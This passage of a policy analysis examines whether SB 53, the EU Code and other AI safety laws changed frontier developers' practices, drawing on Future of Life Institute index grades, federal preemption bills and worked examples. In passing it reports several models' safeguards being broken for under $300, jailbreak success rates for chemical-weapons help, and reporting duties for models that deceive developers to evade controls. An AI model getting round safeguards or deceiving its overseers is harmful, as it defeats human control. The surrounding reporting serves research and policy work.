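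The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, using a written description of what each grade means. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every domain.

The institute turns the letters into numbers, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If three reviewers gave Birch a D, a D- and an F for risk assessment, these would count as 1.0, 0.7 and 0, and Birch would score 0.57 in that domain. If it scored the same in the other five, its overall grade would be an F, because a D- starts at 0.7.

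Tiny differences can therefore change a company's letter grade, so the numerical scores are a better guide. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score fell by 0.03 points, though one passage of the new edition still gives it a C+.

The index also covers much more than catastrophic risk, including privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and military contracts. The reviewers received summaries of the state laws and the Code as background, but did not grade whether companies complied with them.

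### From Winter 2025 to Summer 2026

The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from December 2025, is a convenient baseline because its evidence ended on 8 November 2025, nearly eight weeks before SB 53 took effect. The evidence for the new edition ended five months after the law took effect. The table shows which companies met SB 53's thresholds for a large developer in 2025 and which had signed the Code.

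| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | SB 53's main duties | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | Yes | Refused |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 | No | Not signed |
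| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | No | Not signed |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | No | Not signed |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | | No | Signed |

Signing the Code made no visible difference to whether companies' scores improved. Scores fell by an average of 0.16 points among the four companies that had signed at least the safety chapter and by 0.17 among the four that had not. Meta, which refused to sign, was the only company whose score rose. xAI's score fell by half a point, although it had accepted the safety chapter. Mistral signed and came last, but it has no earlier grade to show whether it was getting better or worse.

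The five companies SB 53 covers lost an average of 0.08 points, while the three Chinese companies, which it does not cover, lost 0.30. The gap favours the law, but with only eight companies it could be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to pick three of the eight as the uncovered group, six (about 11%) give a gap at least as large in the law's favour.

The result also depends on the starting date. In the Summer 2025 edition, Z.ai scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. By December, before SB 53 took effect, Z.ai had gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek 0.65, and much of their later decline reversed this gain. From July 2025 to July 2026, the two Chinese companies gained an average of 0.18 points and the five covered companies gained 0.03. A supporter of SB 53 could therefore accurately cite the change since December, and an opponent the change since July.

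Among the eight companies rated in both editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19 points, although minimum standards should also bring the worst companies closer to the best.

The company with the lowest score isn't necessarily the most dangerous, because a weak model can do less damage. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because of its continuing research. Mistral was probably included because of a rule that at least one company must be European. Of the three failing grades, xAI's is therefore the most worrying for catastrophic risk.

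### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

The domain grades show where the two companies' scores changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) provides the December grades.

| Domain | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
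| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

Meta published a new safety framework in April 2026, which covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers praised its account of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but objected that it does not disclose its thresholds or give Meta's board any power over releases. Meta also improved in practice by running more tests of its models, both internally and with outsiders. The risk assessment grade is supposed to reflect the tests a company has run, regardless of what it has promised.

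SB 53 may have contributed to Meta's improvements, because it requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. But the reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, which could also explain the improvements.

The index may also have influenced Meta directly. In December the institute advised Meta to test its models more thoroughly and to answer the survey, which it had skipped for that edition. By June Meta had done both. Tegmark said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

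xAI did the opposite and failed to return the survey for the first time. Taking part is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The answers also tell reviewers about a company's whistleblowing policy, outside testing and internal use of its models, so a missing survey can lower several grades. xAI's drop from C to D for information sharing accounts for somewhere between 0.12 and 0.22 of the 0.52 points it lost.

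Part of xAI's fall may therefore reflect information it stopped giving the institute rather than a change in how it builds models. But the reviewers also found "gaping holes" in its risk assessments, including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. On its web page for the new edition, the Future of Life Institute lists recent progress at six companies and none at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

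### Frameworks on paper

By June 2026, five of the nine companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These are exactly the five that SB 53 covers. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published none.

All five companies had published their frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be why the frameworks exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces such frameworks to 2023, when a company first tried one out. The law may still stop these companies from withdrawing theirs.

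The Future of Life Institute writes that all five developers published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but its own evidence supports this for only three. The grading sheets in its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and in the new edition show that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta changed their documents between the two. Both editions list the same OpenAI framework from April 2025 and the same xAI framework from August 2025.

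The OpenAI and xAI documents that reviewers graded were the same in both editions. OpenAI's got a C+ each time, but xAI's went from D+ to D, so a company's grade can fall by a third of a letter even when the document under review stays the same. The reviewers may have been reading an outdated xAI document, because Zhu's study of framework revisions includes a later version from December 2025.

The laws' influence is clearest in Anthropic's documents. Its separate compliance framework describes large-scale harm as including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, much like the state definitions. But Anthropic already had the highest score, so this effect doesn't show that the laws improved the weakest developers.

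xAI has a framework with numerical thresholds, which sounds stricter than many of its competitors' documents. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release and nobody has clear authority to make that decision. Suppose Birch's framework states that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous questions, and a test finds that it answers three. If the framework doesn't state what happens next, Birch can release the model anyway and argue that it has followed every word. SB 53 forces a developer to keep its promises, which achieves little when the promise stops at the measurement.

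Mistral is harder to judge because it could have a framework that officials have read and the reviewers haven't. The Code doesn't always require companies to publish their frameworks. The reviewers gave Mistral an F in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-, and said that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about a bank that adapts a model for its own staff, but it doesn't apply to a customer who wants the model to be dangerous. Separately, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that tests of leading models working as autonomous agents found large differences in safety, with open-weight models doing worst.

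Testing models can reveal differences that a framework doesn't show. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported uneven results for four developers covered by SB 53: the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held under attack, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

### Why the index can't settle the question

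SB 53 had been in force for only five months when evidence collection ended, and a company that releases two major models a year might have published only one report under it. Because Newsom signed the law in September 2025, companies may also have begun preparing before evidence collection ended for the December edition, in which case the baseline would already include any resulting improvements.

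The index is an even poorer test of the European rules. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, before collection ended for either set of evidence, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026, after collection had ended for both. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect when collection ended.

Six reviewers worked on both editions, while two left after the first and one joined for the second. If six reviewers graded a company in every domain, replacing one of them with someone a full letter stricter would lower the company's overall score by 0.17 points. The panel doesn't seem to have become stricter in general, since the three leading companies' scores hardly changed. But a change of reviewer could matter more for the lowest-ranked companies, because there is less evidence about them and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing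 evidence. When grading governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain. xAI had an F in that domain in both editions, so the new indicators can explain very little of the fall in its overall score. Meta's grade in the domain went down. If the new indicators were the reason, Meta improved by more than its overall score suggests.

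The Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison group because other laws apply to them. The full report on the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) notes that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports give its companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators. A comparison with them therefore measures the effect of SB 53 relative to Chinese regulation, which was also changing.

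Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This might make every grade too harsh. Changes between editions are less affected, as long as the reviewers were equally harsh both times.

These scores might not show the effect of even a successful law. If SB 53 raised a company's risk assessment grade by a full letter and changed nothing else, the company's overall score would rise by only 0.17 points. DeepSeek's score changed by more than half a point twice within a year, although the company never published a framework.

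The index rules out the claim that the first months of regulation brought a general improvement among the weakest developers, but it doesn't show that SB 53 or the Code failed.

### SaferAI, Stanford and the next edition

SaferAI rates companies' risk management on a percentage scale, as Stelling and colleagues did for twelve safety frameworks. BeSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes ratings in which Anthropic had the best score, 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already found in the industry would have scored 53%.

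The quoted ratings are undated and cover only the top of the scale, so they don't show whether the weakest companies improved. SaferAI's ratings are also not fully independent of the institute's, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. The institute's own reviewers do the grading, however.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The biggest gaps were in information about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

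All three figures predate SB 53's entry into force, so they can't measure its effect. Without the law, voluntary disclosure rose 21 points one year and fell 18 the next. These swings support the argument for a minimum standard that stops companies from becoming more secretive, but they also show that the next rise might not be due to a law. An average can change for other reasons, such as an index adding less open companies or making its criteria stricter.

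The Future of Life Institute describes its index as biannual, but in early December 2026 it still listed the summer edition as the latest. The next edition could be the first to cover the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office's first requests for information and California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If xAI's score recovered in that edition, it would matter a lot whether the company had changed its testing or had only answered the survey again.

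### A study that could isolate the effect of a law

A better study could start by regrading the old evidence. Reviewers would receive documents and test results from before and after SB 53 in random order, with names and dates removed where possible, so that a change of reviewers couldn't be mistaken for a change at the companies. Some documents would still be easy to recognise, so the study should report how often reviewers correctly guessed the company.

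The reviewers would grade what the law requires, such as a risk report with each new model, separately from what it doesn't require, such as watermarks. If xAI's risk reports improved and its watermarks didn't, the law would be a plausible cause. If both improved by the same amount, new managers or a larger budget would be a better explanation.

The study would also need similar companies outside the law. Suppose two start-ups train equally powerful models and each tests them for two days. One has $520 million in revenue, just above SB 53's threshold for a large developer, and the other has $480 million. A year later, the larger one tests for ten days and the smaller one for four. The smaller start-up's two extra days probably have nothing to do with the law's main duties, so the best estimate of the duties' effect is six of the larger one's eight extra days. SB 53 sets no minimum number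 of days, so the effect would have to come from having to publish the results. If the smaller company was copying the larger one, six days would be an underestimate.

Comparing one pair of companies proves very little, and only five developers are clearly covered today, though that number should rise as training runs grow. Illinois's audit duty will allow another comparison, because it will start applying to companies at different times, depending on when they become large. Researchers could measure how each company changes after its own starting date and compare that with companies whose status under the duty didn't change that year.

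Researchers should measure how models behave as well as what companies publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a promising source because it has reports on 78 models and keeps its test questions private, so developers can't train on them. It puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If this figure fell faster at companies covered by a new duty than at uncovered ones after the duty began, that would be much stronger evidence of improvement than a longer safety framework.

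A company could lower its figure by making its model refuse almost everything. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that would help detect this, because it also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

Neither source covers models that companies keep for internal use, or records how long anyone tested them. Researchers would need the companies' own logs for that, which Illinois's auditors will be able to see. The state could let independent researchers study the full audits in confidence and publish results without naming companies, though with only five large developers, it might be easy to guess which company each result describes.

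## Effects on careful developers and on stricter laws

The case for a floor depends on the assumption that raising the least careful developer's standards doesn't lower anyone else's. Careful companies could lower their standards to the legal minimum, or Congress could pass a national minimum that overrides stricter state laws. Some supporters expect a floor to have the opposite effect on careful companies. Their assurance argument is that a developer can more easily keep a burdensome promise if the law makes its rivals do the same.

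### Promises that depend on rivals

Suppose Alder has promised to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and its newest model fails. A three-month delay would cost Alder $300 million if Cedar kept selling a similar model, because customers would switch. If Cedar had to delay too, Alder would lose only $50 million. Alder's managers care about safety and would give up $100 million for it.

If Alder thinks there is a 50% chance that Cedar will also delay, it expects to lose $175 million by keeping its promise, so it breaks it. If a law raises that chance to 90%, the expected loss falls to $75 million and Alder keeps its promise. Alder needs the chance to be above 80%, so a weakly enforced law would not be enough. If Alder's managers would give up only $40 million for safety, they would break the promise even if Cedar were certain to delay, and only a legal duty on Alder itself would help.

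The argument works only if the law requires the costly step. SB 53 requires Cedar to publish and follow a safety framework, but Cedar has to delay a dangerous model only if its own framework requires it. The law therefore gives Alder very little assurance that Cedar would delay such a model.

In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These companies may sincerely want assurance that others would stop too, but a company that never expected to pause could safely say the same thing.

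The opposite argument is that a legal minimum changes what managers think they owe the public. Once the minimum exists, Alder's finance director can ask why the company spends $60 million a year on tests that the law doesn't require. There is some evidence for this effect outside AI. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. AI companies may not respond as parents did, but a company with billions in revenue could easily pay a $1 million fine and might see it the same way.

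### How four companies qualified their promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. The companies' frameworks do this in different ways.

| Company | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them. 2026: drops the unilateral promise |
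| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold, or take other protective steps, if it reaches a threshold too early | 2025: may adopt the measures only if other organisations adopt similar ones |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model whose critical risk it can't reduce | Same document: a danger counts only if the model would "uniquely" enable it |

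OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must confirm that the overall danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The 2025 framework still called for halting development at the critical level until OpenAI had worked out suitable safeguards.

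Meta's condition is less obvious. If Birch, the least careful developer, has already released a model that can help with an attack, Meta can argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable that attack, which makes it easier for Meta to release a similar model. The institute's criticism came after Meta published a new framework in April 2026.

Anthropic's 2024 clause required it to press the US government for regulation if the company lowered its safeguards because of a rival. The February 2026 version went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company still said it would delay development if it was ahead of its rivals and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

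### Law, competition or neither

The state laws can't explain the changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which came in April and February 2025, months before California passed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, so the law could have contributed, since a promise is riskier to make when the state can enforce it. But Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, which may have kept the state from enforcing this promise, and that makes fear of a fine a weaker explanation.

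Anthropic's stated reasons were mostly about competition and the lack of regulation. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, that it was often hard to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The last two reasons would apply even without competitors.

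Competition is the best explanation for the conditional clauses, since three of them refer to what other developers do. But a company that just wanted more freedom might write the same clauses. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the changes a "moving goalpost".

On this evidence, a minimum that required every leading developer to delay a dangerous model might have kept some of these promises in place. The current laws don't test that idea, because none sets a common rule for when to pause. There is little sign so far that these laws have made careful companies less careful overall, since the three highest scores in the institute's index barely changed after SB 53 took effect.

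### Compliance costs and established companies

Critics often say that safety rules protect established companies. If compliance cost every company a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, 2% for one with $500 million and 20% for one with $50 million. A large company might willingly pay it if the rule kept a new competitor out.

The three state laws mostly avoid this by placing their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Not all large companies have asked for rules that burden small ones. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Governor Newsom to exempt smaller developers from duties that larger companies could more easily bear. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) also warned against liability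 rules that might drive start-ups out of California.

Exemptions for small companies are a problem when one of them has a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, deals with this better than the state laws do because it counts spending as well as revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a large developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up funded mostly by investors could easily meet that test. A laboratory with no revenue could not meet it, however much it spent, but would still have to report serious incidents.

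According to an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, this approach spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". That seems right for most start-ups, since very few spend $1 billion on AI.

Protecting established companies can help reduce catastrophic risk. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, adding firms shifted resources from safety to speed. But protection could also raise prices for customers, and it would make it harder for a more careful new company to replace the incumbents. Current laws are too light for either effect to be large.

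### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A federal minimum can leave states free to require more, or it can override their laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. If Congress required two weeks of safety tests and Illinois required four, a developer selling nationwide would have to do four weeks unless the federal law preempted the Illinois one. With preemption, two weeks would be enough, and companies that had done four could cut back.

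Without any rules, the five developers in the earlier example have yearly risks of 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. Suppose state laws cap each developer's risk at 2%.

| Rules in force | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| State cap of 2%, no federal law | 5.9% |
| Federal cap of 5%, states keep theirs | 5.9% |
| Federal cap of 5%, states lose theirs | 8.8% |
| Federal cap of 1%, states lose theirs | 3.9% |
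| States lose theirs before federal duties begin | 13.6% |

A federal rule that preempts state laws can therefore be an improvement if it is strict enough. But preemption also stops states from responding to new dangers, so a good federal rule could become inadequate while Congress debates updating it.

Companies have a legitimate complaint about following several similar laws. If California, New York and Illinois each require a slightly different report on the same test, the extra paperwork doesn't make the model safer. Governments can solve this by accepting one another's reports while keeping the stricter duties.

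### OpenAI's proposal to California

Before SB 53 passed, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that national bodies can run tests that a state can't, including ones that require sensitive information and expertise in national security. He also said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American rivals.

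The argument about testing is strong, but the proposal rewards developers for signing rather than for acting safely. If Birch signed the Code and then skipped a required test, California would still have to consider it compliant. The AI Office couldn't fine Birch until August 2026. A federal agreement might also cover much less than the state law. For example, OpenAI's agreement with CAISI concerned tests of abilities relevant to national security. Those tests don't show whether a company protects whistleblowers or reports incidents.

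SB 53 adopted a narrower version. California may let developers report serious incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's own, but only if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rule also breaks SB 53. This avoids duplicate reports without lowering the minimum.

### Four plans in Congress

Congress has considered much broader changes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban would have displaced state laws without replacing them with similar safety duties. The 2026 proposals include national duties but differ greatly in how they treat state laws.

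| Proposal | Main duties | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits every six months | Court orders to comply | Bars laws specifically regulating model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar, with yearly compliance audits and closer checks on the largest developers | Emergency orders | Bars new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
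| Senate draft, September | Duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe | Government could block some releases | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Emergency orders | Lets states require more |

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would preempt any state law that specifically regulates what a developer does to a model before release, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough. This covers much more than catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use a released model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general laws.

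The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the plan as "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The plan would be stricter in some respects. Outside auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, while Illinois's auditors mainly check whether the developer kept its promises. Contractors would get whistleblower protection, which California's SB 53 doesn't give them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some incidents would become reportable before anyone was hurt. But developers would usually have 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and they would no longer have to report a model solely because it deceived them to evade controls.

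The three-year limit applies to the federal framework and audit duties as well as to preemption. If Congress didn't renew them, the national minimum would disappear just as the states regained their powers. Audits would have to begin within a year of enactment, so developers would be audited for only about two years.

The auditors might not be ready by then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the bill depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. If Congress abolished the state laws first, there could be a period with no working state or federal rules.

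Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it was harmful overall because of its preemption. That judgment is reasonable if states would otherwise keep strengthening their laws, but if most of them would have stopped at SB 53, the federal audits might be worth more than the states' lost freedom to go further.

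### What the July bill changed

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments. According to Capitol Releases, the change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the word "new" doesn't seem to protect existing laws. Unlike the June clause, this one has no end date.

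Read literally, the clause might let a state ban unreasonably risky releases, as New York's original bill would have done, because a ban isn't a duty to disclose, audit or report. Companies would probably challenge such a law, and a court might find that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

The bill would also fix a big weakness of the state laws. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Birch might then no longer be able to promise only "appropriate" testing. Outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers (with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years) had reduced their risks to an acceptable level.

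"Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $40 billion, so the model could pass. A very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. Assessors would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody knows how to measure either well.

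In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Orders would normally extend to later models trained substantially on the suspended model's output, which would stop a company from evading an order through distillation. None of the three state laws has a comparable power.

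### The Senate draft and the November plans

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report on a draft bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators negotiating it were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

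Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough for the bill to cover. If the final bill left out xAI and Meta, which California's law covers, but still overrode state laws, those two companies would have fewer duties than before. In the five-developer example, this would be like replacing a cap on all five developers with a stricter cap that exempts the riskiest one. The senators hadn't published the bill's text, so the definition of which companies it covers could still change.

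The Senate talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also found no consensus that month and noted that President Trump still opposed regulation. The White House has argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

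On 19 November, after the midterm elections, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Republican, Celeste Maloy, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Of the four plans, the outline has the clearest promise to keep stronger state laws, but its sponsors are still writing the bill's text. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full bill to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

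LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the original version, H.R. 9925, as pending in committee since 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. Trump would still have to sign that standard into law, unless two thirds of each house voted to override his veto.
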